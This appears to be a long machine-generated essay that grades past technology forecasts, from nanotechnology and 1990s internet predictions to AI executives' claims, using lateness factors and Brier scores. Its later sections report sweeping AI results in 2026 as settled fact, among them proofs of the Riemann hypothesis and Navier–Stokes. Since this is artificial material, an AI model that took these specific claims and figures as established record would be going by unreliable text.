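Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* says that nanotechnology is "decidedly no longer what it used to be". By 2003 the word covered so many kinds of research that Drexler had begun to call his goal "molecular manufacturing". Both sides benefited from sharing the word. The New Atlantis argued that lawmakers who voted for nanotechnology funding thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, not in stain-free trousers. Drexler's supporters could point to a growing field with billions of dollars in funding, although hardly any of it went to assemblers.

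A grader can deal with this by replacing "nanotechnology" in an old prediction with the definition its author used at the time. "Nanotechnology will transform medicine" then becomes one of two claims, depending on the author. In Drexler's version, machines that handle individual molecules will repair cells, and lipid nanoparticles do not count towards that. In the initiative's version, medicine will use structures between 1 and 100 nanometres, and the vaccines are a good example.

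Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* distinguishes three categories that can label the separate entries. Incremental nanotechnology improves ordinary materials, evolutionary nanotechnology includes better lasers and drug capsules, and radical nanotechnology is Drexler's. The grader also has to search for other names for the same idea, because a search of Drexler's later work for "nanotechnology" alone would miss his predictions about molecular manufacturing.

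## Grading the predictions about the internet

Predictions made in the 1990s about the internet are easier to interpret than old nanotechnology forecasts, for which a grader has to work out which kind of nanotechnology the speaker meant. Far more of the internet predictions also survive. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. A professor and 65 students collected the statements in 2003 but did not grade them, because they thought it was too soon to judge most.

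The collectors began with a list of 200 "Internet personalities", which probably favoured people who were still well known in 2003. Elon University also acknowledges that the archive has slightly too much from Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who wrote whole books of predictions. *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005), a book based on the archive, lists things that people expected the internet to end, including taxes, books, television, copyright, political parties and commuting, all of which still exist. New Statesman (2016) recommended the archive to readers who wanted more "weird and wonderful" predictions, but a random sample would be more informative. Grading 200 randomly chosen entries would give the archive's hit rate to within about 7 percentage points.

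Without such a sample, the next best option is to use texts that each contain many claims. Three suitable ones are Negroponte's *Being Digital* (1995), Gates's *The Road Ahead* (1995), and "The Long Boom", a 1997 *Wired* cover story by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden.

### Pocket computers and a billion users

In 1995 Gates, then head of Microsoft, described a "wallet PC" that would handle messages, schedules, photographs and maps, and find its position by satellite. According to Quartz, he also expected video on demand to replace scheduled television. Both predictions came true. Apple introduced the iPhone 12 years later, and streaming overtook traditional television in the United States in the early 2020s. Gates was less accurate about the details, expecting phones to keep looking much the same and cable and telephone companies to lead the change in television.

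Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, gave more numbers. *He's the man they call the digital Nostradamus*, Grossman's review of his book, lists his predictions that a billion people would be online by 2000 and that video rental stores would be out of business within ten years. He liked to say that if he was wrong, it was "only for 10 minutes".

Negroponte's prediction of a billion internet users came true about five years late. *Developing Countries To Spur Innovation In E-Commerce, Says Negroponte* (Internet News, 1999) reports a speech that year in which he said he had first made the prediction six years earlier. The internet had about 14 million users in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and a billion around 2005, which gives a lateness factor of about 1.6. If the grader counts users, the pace multiplier is 0.35. Counting doublings makes more sense because the number of users was growing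 by a percentage each year. Reaching a billion from 14 million takes 6.2 doublings, and 4.7 had happened by 2000, so the multiplier is 0.76.

In the same speech he said he had predicted about $1 trillion of online commerce by the end of 2000. The US Census Bureau counted about that much in electronic sales in the United States that year. But more than 90 percent were sales between businesses, and many of those were made over private networks older than the web. Americans spent less than $30 billion at online stores.

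The rental stores took about 15 years to disappear instead of ten, counting to Blockbuster's bankruptcy in 2010. *Being Digital* was also badly wrong in predicting that in 2000 more people would entertain themselves on the internet than with the television networks. Reviewers disagree about the book as a whole. Mumbrella titled its piece *14 years on, Negroponte was right about most things*, while PopMatters credits him with foreseeing automated recommendations but finds his voice-controlled devices and miniature holograms foolish.

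George Gilder, who wrote an investment newsletter about telecommunications, made the boldest forecasts about the network itself. Gilder's law is that bandwidth triples every year. Fibre-optic capacity did grow extremely fast in the late 1990s, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that US internet traffic only doubled each year from 1997. Over five years, that is a 32-fold increase instead of a 243-fold one, or 0.63 times the predicted number of doublings. The gap was expensive for companies that had laid far more cable than anyone needed, and Global Crossing, one of Gilder's favourites, went bankrupt in 2002.

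### Distance, governments and peace

Negroponte also expected technology to free work and life from the constraints of place. The tools for this exist, and many friendships now depend on them. But only about 14 percent of American workers worked mainly from home in 2023, so most people's jobs still limit where they can live.

Negroponte's political predictions were vaguer. Elon University records him writing in 1995 that "the nation-state may go away", which earns no credit because of the "may". *Being Global* makes the firmer claim that worldwide access "will result in" local identity as well as "global understanding and peace". More than 60 percent of the world's population is now online, yet the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946. The predicted peace has not arrived, though this doesn't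 show that the internet causes wars. According to the Long Now Foundation, Negroponte called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet" in 2013. A base rate would have helped here, because, as Elon University points out, people had also predicted that the telegraph, radio, telephone and television would bring world peace.

John Perry Barlow, an internet activist, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Much of the declaration concerns what governments ought to do, which a grader should not score. But Barlow also made a factual claim, that governments had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". By 2000 a French court had ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and China was building a national system of filters. Many people shared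 Barlow's view. According to a column quoted by Linux Today, there was a general belief that "the state would wither away".

Experts who made forecasts a decade later were more divided about politics. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed eight questions about 2020 that Elon University and the Pew Research Center had put to technology experts between 2005 and 2011. Of those who answered, 72 percent expected much more efficient and responsive institutions, and 51 percent expected technology firms to protect users from governments. But 56 percent rejected the idea that the internet would greatly increase social tolerance. These percentages measure how many experts held a view, not how likely they thought each outcome was. If 56 percent of experts think an event slightly more likely than not, the group's average probability could be close to 50 percent. Vogels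 and colleagues also chose the eight questions afterwards, and several of the experts they interviewed again had been right.

### The Long Boom

In July 1997, *Wired* promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world" on its cover. Inside, Schwartz and Leyden wrote that the world was entering a period of growth that could eventually "double the world's economy every dozen years" (quoted by Slope of Hope). Doubling in twelve years requires growth of 5.9 percent a year. Their later book gave a range of 4 to 6 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

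Over the 25 years to 2022, the world economy grew by about 3.5 percent a year, according to the International Monetary Fund. It became about 2.4 times as large, whereas doubling every dozen years would have made it 4.2 times as large. The economic historian Angus Maddison put world growth at 3.0 percent a year from 1973 to 1998, so the speed-up ratio was about 1.2. Growth had been faster between 1950 and 1973, at 4.9 percent a year, so the prediction of a boom "on a scale never experienced before" was wrong.

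Their predictions about poverty were more accurate. The share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for prices, fell from about 30 percent to 9 percent. Much of that fall happened in China. They had expected China's rise, but they also thought it would make the country more democratic.

The article made many narrower claims, and its critics quote the embarrassing ones. The claims below come from two of these critiques, *The end of the Long Boom* by the journalist Dunn (2022) and *The Curse of the Long Boom* by Karpf.

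| Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Intel built one in 2005 | Yes, early |
| Videophones catch on around 2005 | Skype added video in 2006, the iPhone in 2010 | Yes, slightly late |
| US tax revenue solves the deficit by about 2000 | Surpluses from 1998 to 2001, then deficits | Partly |
| Russia has a solid economy by about 2005, with little risk of a reversal | Strong growth in 2005; invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 | Partly |
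| Britain joins the euro in the early 2000s | It never did | No |
| Electric cars end the age of oil in 2008 | Oil reached a record price that year | No |
| People land on Mars by 2020 | Not by December 2026 | No |

Karpf presents the claim about the deficit as painful to read today, but it was correct at its deadline. The economic half of the claim about Russia would also have been graded correct in 2005. Both show that a prediction can be correct on its date and look ridiculous 20 years later.

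Leyden's own grade was much higher. In a later essay that Karpf quotes, he writes that the story "pretty much played out by 2020", and cites the four billion people online, Apple's value and the rise of the Dow Jones index from 5,000 to 30,000. He chose those measures after seeing the results. Dunn attributes the stock market's long rise mainly to central banks, which made borrowing extremely cheap after 2008, rather than to technology.

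### Ten ways to be wrong

The article's most admired part is a sidebar of ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. In 2021 it spread on Twitter, where some readers called it "scary accurate", and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it was genuine. Leyden says that all ten happened in some form. By July 2022, when the 25 years ended, they stood like this:

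| Spoiler | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A new cold war between the US and China | Trade war from 2018 | Partly |
| New technologies fail to raise productivity | Faster growth until 2004, then slow growth | Partly |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | It did both | Yes |
| European integration halts | Eleven formerly communist countries joined the EU; Britain left | No |
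| Climate change disrupts the food supply | More heat and drought, but no lasting global shortage | Partly |
| Crime and terrorism make the world retreat in fear | Terrorism rose after 2001, but US crime fell | Partly |
| Pollution causes a surge in cancer | US cancer death rates kept falling | No |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail | Record oil prices in 2008, but solar power became cheap | Partly |
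| A plague kills 200 million people | COVID killed roughly 15 to 25 million | Partly |
| A backlash stops progress dead | Brexit and new tariffs, but progress continued | Partly |

The list of predictions scores 80 percent if those graded "partly" correct get full credit and 10 percent if they get none. Readers astonished by the list had mostly matched its headings to events and ignored the details.

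The authors deserve some credit for telling readers what to worry about, and each spoiler can have its own entry in the record, like any other prediction. But a correct spoiler can't make up for a wrong prediction of the boom. Otherwise, anyone could predict prosperity, add a list of disasters and be right whatever happened. Karpf calls such scenarios predictions "with built-in plausible deniability". The Good Men Project likewise argues that futurists who offer only one scenario have turned it into a forecast.

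The ten spoilers could also make the boom unlikely even if each one was improbable. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of happening within 25 years, independently of the others, and any one of them would have ended the boom. The chance of avoiding all ten was then 0.9^10, or 35 percent, which is too low to justify the claim that "we're facing 25 years of prosperity". For the boom to be 80 percent likely, each spoiler's chance would have to be only about 2 percent. That is far too low for a surge in energy prices, which had already happened twice in the 1970s.

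Leyden now says that the spoilers "still did not stop the overarching story". If so, they were never conditions for failure, and it is hard to see what would have been. The banking crisis of 2008, which did most to end the boom, was not on the list. World growth averaged about 4 percent a year until 2007, within the range in the book, and about 3 percent after the crisis.

Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) describes a video in which Schwartz says that it is "very easy" to imagine how things go wrong and much harder to imagine how they go right. If so, the sidebar was the easy part of the article to write. A failure condition deserves more credit when it commits the forecaster to a specific test, such as "if world growth averages less than 4 percent in the ten years to 2007, we were wrong." Even then, the credit is for making the claim gradable, not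 for its accuracy.

### The sceptics

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had become famous for tracking down a hacker, attacked the hype in *Newsweek* in February 1995. Elon University preserves the sentence that people still quote. It makes three predictions:

- **"No online database will replace your daily newspaper."** This was mostly wrong. Newspaper circulation in most developed countries has fallen by more than half since 2000, and in 2010 the owners of *Newsweek* sold the magazine for $1, as CNNMoney (2014) notes.
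- **"No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher."** This was right. Quartz marks all three predictions wrong, but concedes that online learning did not replace classrooms.
- **"No computer network will change the way government works."** This is vague but looks wrong, since most Americans now file their taxes online and governments run surveillance and propaganda over the network.

Stoll also mocked Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books over the internet ("Uh, sure"), but Amazon opened five months later. He also dismissed the idea that shops would become obsolete. That dismissal has held up better, because about five-sixths of US retail sales still happen offline. Stoll later called the article a "howler", which is too harsh on parts of it.

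Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, made a much more precise prediction. In December 1995 he wrote in *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". According to Elon University, one of his arguments was that flat monthly fees could not pay for the capacity that growth would need. The internet did not collapse, and in April 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of about 1,000 people.

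Metcalfe's column had not defined a collapse. Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, objected that the internet is a collection of separate networks, which could hardly all fail together. Metcalfe's test was a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. According to Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, the worst outage of 1996 was the failure of the online service AOL in August, in which users lost 118 million hours. That was about 12 percent of the threshold.

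A fixed threshold gets easier to reach as the internet grows. AOL had about 6.2 million subscribers and was down for 19 hours, so Metcalfe seems to have counted every subscriber for the whole outage. By the same method, the six-hour outage of Facebook and its other apps in October 2021, with about 3.5 billion users, amounted to about 21 gigalapses, yet nobody thought the internet had collapsed. A threshold set as a share of all users' time would have remained more useful.

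### The internet and the fax machine

The economist Paul Krugman made the most famous sceptical prediction in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), a June 1998 column for the technology magazine *The Red Herring*. He mocked Herman Kahn's forecasts for the year 2000 as too optimistic, then added six of his own. He predicted that productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998, but it rose. He said inflation would probably exceed 3 percent in 1999, but consumer prices rose by about 2.2 percent. He did better in predicting a shortage of raw materials within 20 years, since oil and food prices soared in 2008. According to Econlib (2010), this was the only one of the six that came true.

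Krugman's prediction about the internet has two parts. The first, that its growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other", was plainly wrong, as he has admitted. The second is that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would turn out to have been "no greater than the fax machine's". This part is much harder to grade, and BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* calls it much more interesting.

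Critics often use the stock market to grade these predictions. Snopes quotes Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who pointed out in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth over $700 billion, more than the GDP of all but 18 countries. But a company's value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP is one year's output. Some of those profits also came at the expense of older businesses, such as newspapers and bookshops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a similar test in May 2000, asking whether the network equipment maker Cisco alone was worth more than the whole fax industry. Hanson (2000), in *Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, replied that Krugman was allowing himself "a little hyperbole". Within two and a half years Cisco had lost more than 80 percent of its value, although the internet had kept growing.

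Krugman later defended himself with productivity figures. He found no great boom in the 25-year growth rates of output per hour or total factor productivity, only a modest acceleration from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and concluded that the sceptics had won "hands down". He also asked whether broadband had made more difference than the washing machine. The question is reasonable, but the washing machine mattered far more than the fax machine, his original comparison, so he was defending a different claim.

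To call Krugman's original comparison wrong, a grader needs to estimate how much smaller the economy would have been without each technology. Suppose the fax machine saved a third of American workers ten minutes in a 40-hour week, and the internet saved the same people half an hour by 2005. The fax machine would then have raised output by about 0.14 percent and the internet by about 0.42 percent. The internet's effect would be three times as large, but spread over ten years it would add only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, too little to notice in the statistics. The lack of a boom therefore doesn't show that the comparison was right.

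Those minutes are invented, and real estimates would have to include new businesses as well as time saved. The claim is probably wrong, because by 2005 the internet could do nearly everything a fax machine could and much more. It is wrong by a wide margin if economic impact includes the value people get from free digital services. Without real estimates for both technologies, though, a grader should say only that the claim is probably wrong.

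### The scorecard

These grades are as of December 2026. A "yes" means that the prediction was right, including when it said that something would not happen.

| Prediction | Capability | Adoption | Measured effect | Social consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 1995: a pocket computer in place of the wallet | Yes | Yes | – | – | iPhone after 12 years |
| Gates, 1995: video on demand displaces scheduled television | Yes | Yes | – | – | More than 25 years |
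| Negroponte: a billion users by 2000 | – | Yes | – | – | Factor about 1.6 |
| Negroponte, 1995: work and life free of place | Yes | No | – | Partly | No deadline |
| Negroponte: worldwide access brings peace | – | Yes | – | No | No deadline |
| Barlow, 1996: governments cannot enforce their rules online | – | – | – | No | Wrong by 2000 |
| Gilder, 1990s: bandwidth triples every year | Yes | – | Partly | – | Pace multiplier 0.63 for traffic |
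| Schwartz and Leyden, 1997: a 25-year boom | Partly | – | No | Partly | Ended July 2022 |
| Stoll, 1995: newspapers survive online rivals | – | No | – | – | No deadline |
| Stoll, 1995: no CD-ROM replaces a good teacher | – | – | – | Yes | Right so far |
| Metcalfe, 1995: the internet collapses in 1996 | No | – | – | – | Missed the deadline |
| Krugman, 1998: growth of the internet slows drastically | – | No | – | – | A billion users by 2005 |
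| Krugman, 1998: no more economic impact than the fax | – | – | Probably no | – | Due 2005 |

Gates and Negroponte did best on adoption, which the sceptics got wrong. Stoll's one clear success was predicting that people would keep something they already had. Only three predictions from either side came true by a stated date, and none was about the internet. They were the billion-transistor chip, the American budget surplus and Krugman's shortage of raw materials.

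## Grading AI leaders' claims so far

Most of the internet predictions reached their deadlines years ago. The heads of the AI companies have made most of their claims since 2023, and only a few of those have reached theirs. These are the easiest to grade, although several of the grades depend on a word or two in the original claim.

### Whose code?

On 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all" of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The second part gets no score because he said "may". The first part has a threshold and a final deadline of 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic, but then spoke of "the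 world" in which AI would do this, which suggests code in general.

If Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write all code in 12 months meant everyone's code, it was wrong. *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* cites AI's share of code as about 25 percent at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30 percent at Microsoft by mid-2025. Google's figure is older than the prediction, but Microsoft's falls within the period it covered. A grader would need newer figures from many more companies to judge whether the prediction has come true since.

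If he meant Anthropic's code, he was late. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90 percent of it, which would make the lateness factor about 1.2, measured against the six-month deadline. Others dispute the 90 percent figure. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude, its model, wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (October 2026). That was 18 months after the prediction, so the factor is at most 3 if the filing is right.

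The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked the claim "false in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts as a measure because a short script can produce any number of lines. The filing, which put daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, illustrates the problem. If that figure measured useful work, an engineer would now do in a week what took most of a year in 2024.

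In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar forecast but specified whose code he meant. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own work on coding agents. Anyone with access to Meta's records could check whether it did.

### Agents at work

In *Reflections*, a post from January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to how much companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.) Because of the word "may", this claim gets no score either. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known AI predictions, nevertheless marks it as missed. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also treats it as a failure. He quotes a firmer claim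 by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, that ChatGPT would begin "doing things in the real world for you" in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

If we ignore the "may", the two parts of Altman's sentence deserve different grades. People did use some agents for work in 2025. In a September announcement quoted by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic said its programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Agents for everyday errands did much worse. OpenAI released one in July, with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people used it.

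A material change in companies' output is much harder to find. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance work, the best agent scored only 2.5 percent in October 2025. The best score is now 41.3 percent, so a similar prediction for 2026 would have looked more reasonable.

### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Reuters' *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which gave him until April 2026.

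Neither version came true on time. The AI Forecast Ledger rates the prediction as missed. Jessicata calls it "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. If "probably" means 65 to 85 percent, as it did to most of the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey, Musk's Brier score is between 0.42 and 0.72 (lower is better).

Musk has since given several other dates:

| When he said it | What AI will be able to do | Due |
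|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
| 2025 | Be smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Outperform people in every field | End of 2027 or 2028 |

The last row comes from Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says that in August Musk simply pushed the old date back from 2025 to 2027. The claims differ slightly, because the newer one leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat people at every digital task, which is a higher standard than being smarter overall. Marcus is right about the dates, though. In the 29 months between the two statements, the deadline moved back 24 months, so the predicted event came only about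 five months closer.

As of December 2026, the 2024 prediction is partly true. AI can now solve mathematical problems that no person could, but it still does worse than a professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The lateness factor is at least 1.5.

Morris also reported that Musk said AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. In the longer quotation that Marcus gives, Musk predicts that the total "sentient compute" of AI will probably exceed that of all humans. Nobody knows how to measure sentient compute, so this forecast can't be scored in 2029 either.

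### AI mathematicians

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the most successful of these predictions. In July 2025 he said it was "likely" that "world-class mathematicians" based on AI would emerge within a year.

As the year ended, the evidence was mixed. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Roytburg (2026) reported in July that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. Five weeks later, in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier and Rafi (2026) still thought AI was "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", although it was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers.

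That judgment soon looked out of date. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of other open problems in October, and in November Alpöge and Anthropic's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis. A grader who counts the forecast as met only in October gets a lateness factor of 1.25. A stricter grader could object that a world-class mathematician also decides which questions are worth asking, and that people chose most of these problems. But Schmidt was much closer than Marcus, who had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

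If "likely" means 60 to 80 percent and the grader accepts the July evidence, Schmidt's Brier score is between 0.04 and 0.16. If the grader insists on October, the prediction failed and the score is between 0.36 and 0.64. A difference of three months turns a good score into a bad one, so the lateness factor needs to appear beside the score.

### Who came closest

By the AI Forecast Ledger's count, one of five settled forecasts had come true by August 2026. The three from company leaders (Amodei, Altman and Musk) had all failed. The one success was a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The website picks "the loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

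The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a much kinder verdict on the leaders. He compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the figures he gives:

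| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task AI can do 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4 percent | 5.7 percent |
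| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error is in the last row, where the researchers expected a wait of nearly 30 years and the event took less than two, a lateness factor of about 0.06. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

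One forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marked this false, but he was off by only about nine months, compared with 28 years for the median researcher.

Todd's rule is that things the leaders said would happen in six months actually happened in six to 18, a lateness factor of 1 to 3. The rule agrees with the ledger better than it seems to, because a prediction with a lateness factor of 2 is still false on its due date. Of the four claims above, Schmidt's fits the rule, and so does Amodei's if he meant Anthropic's code. Musk's could still fit, but only because he was predicting 21 months ahead, which extends his deadline under the rule to the middle of 2029.

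The rule has other weaknesses. Todd chose the leaders' claims informally, so another grader might pick different ones and get a different range. He also had a stake in the result, since critics had accused him of believing the leaders' hype. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of the forecasts in the table went wrong because forecasters misjudged this, so several misses may amount to one mistake.

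It is also unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. If leaders take up to three times as long as they predict, a five-year forecast could take 15 years. If they are up to a year late whatever the horizon, it could take six. Amodei seems to see his own record in something like the second way. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A delay of one or two years means a six-month forecast takes three to five times as long as predicted, but it hardly matters for a ten-year forecast.

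Leaders can also be too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond. In mathematics, the more significant discoveries came more than a year early.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

Few leaders publish enough numbers for anyone to calculate a pace multiplier. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the independent forecasters of the AI Futures Project, contains enough numbers to do so. In it, AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario is a useful comparison because its dates are about as early as the boldest leaders'.

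In February 2026 the group averaged the pace multipliers for its 2025 predictions, category by category, and concluded that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, its preliminary estimate was about 75 percent. In October, Todd cited a later update of 70 to 90 percent. If the pace stays constant, these figures correspond to lateness factors of about 1.5, 1.3, and 1.1 to 1.4.

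One of the results depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had predicted. But the graph the group published in April 2025 contained an error that made the predicted growth too steep, and actual growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. A strict grader should use 0.66 because readers saw the graph, although 1.04 is a better measure of how good the model was.

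In another case, the group concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was similar to its original estimate for the beginning. A measure that needs this much judgment is a poor choice for testing a forecast.

Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. For September 2026, the predicted figure for the scenario's leading company was $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd's figures.

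At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. The group expects the real dates to be later, because companies can't keep expanding their computing power and staff so quickly. It also says the scenario showed the single most likely course of events at the time, which can reach superintelligence considerably earlier than the date by which the authors thought it more likely than not.

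### Thirty-four years of mathematics in six months

None of these grades shows whether AI is producing "a century in a decade". The best evidence for a speed-up that large comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when mathematicians or AI solved them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

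Six months therefore produced at least 34 years' worth of solutions, a speed-up of at least 68 (34 / 0.5). The baseline could be unfairly low if those 34 years were unusually slow. But even compared with the best earlier year, when four of the problems were solved, the recent rate of 64 a year is 16 times as fast, well above the required 10.

The ratio covers half a year, though, and the claim covers ten years. If AI solved no more of these problems before 2036, the decade's total would be about 34 years' worth of progress, a ratio of only 3.4. If AI kept up its present rate, it would finish a century's worth within another year. A century's worth at the old pace is about 90 problems, so AI would need to solve fewer than 60 more. The list would run out soon after that, and the grader would need a new one. The remaining problems are probably harder than the ones AI has already solved.

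A list of famous problems also leaves out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before its October release and published results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. That is about 234 complete solutions, or 6 percent of the problems it tried. This is still a remarkable number for one release, especially since each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

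Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent, and the rest are mostly general proofs. This does not fit the sceptical explanation that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be found by searching.

It is harder to tell whether solved problems measure mathematical progress. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to become useful "if and when" mathematicians understand the new ideas in them. A grader who counts what people understand, rather than what has been proved, would get a much lower ratio for now. One forecaster quoted by jessicata predicted in 2025 that AI would dominate pure mathematics within five years without affecting technology, because most of the subject has no practical application. The part about mathematics came true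 in about a year, and there is no sign yet that the part about technology is wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the claim concerns average progress across all fields, so the result depends on how much weight mathematics gets in that average. Suppose mathematics moves 68 times as fast as before and everything else stays at its normal speed. If mathematics makes up 1 percent of the average, overall progress is 1.7 times as fast as before. Mathematics would have to make up about 13 percent for overall progress to be 10 times as fast.

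### Productivity and medicine

The economy shows no comparable change. US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That is close to the average since 1890, so the speed-up ratio is about 1 rather than 10.

Growth was also at the low end of its range over the past two years, so it has not risen as the models have improved. Total factor productivity looks no better. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg comment that the San Francisco Fed's latest estimates "are not pretty" and compare badly with the dot-com years. Most forecasters got this right, including Todd, who expected the economy to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while".

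These figures are weak evidence about the decade as a whole, because the third quarter ended before OpenAI released its mathematics results, and factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors. But the figures are evidence against the claim that a century's worth of economic progress has already begun.

Amodei's claim is about biology and medicine, so neither the mathematics nor the productivity figures can settle it. The mathematics gives some support to one step of his argument, that someone clever enough could make many new discoveries. His critics doubt that AI can get round slow experiments, and the mathematics can't test that step because proofs don't require experiments.

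The medical evidence so far is encouraging but modest. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current AI, and a trial that began today might not have results until the 2030s.

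Amodei thinks a very effective drug could go from discovery to patients in about a year. At that pace, patients would not benefit from a discovery made in late 2026 until late 2027, and national death rates would change later still. The lack of a medical revolution in December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against his forecast.

### Has Amodei's clock started?

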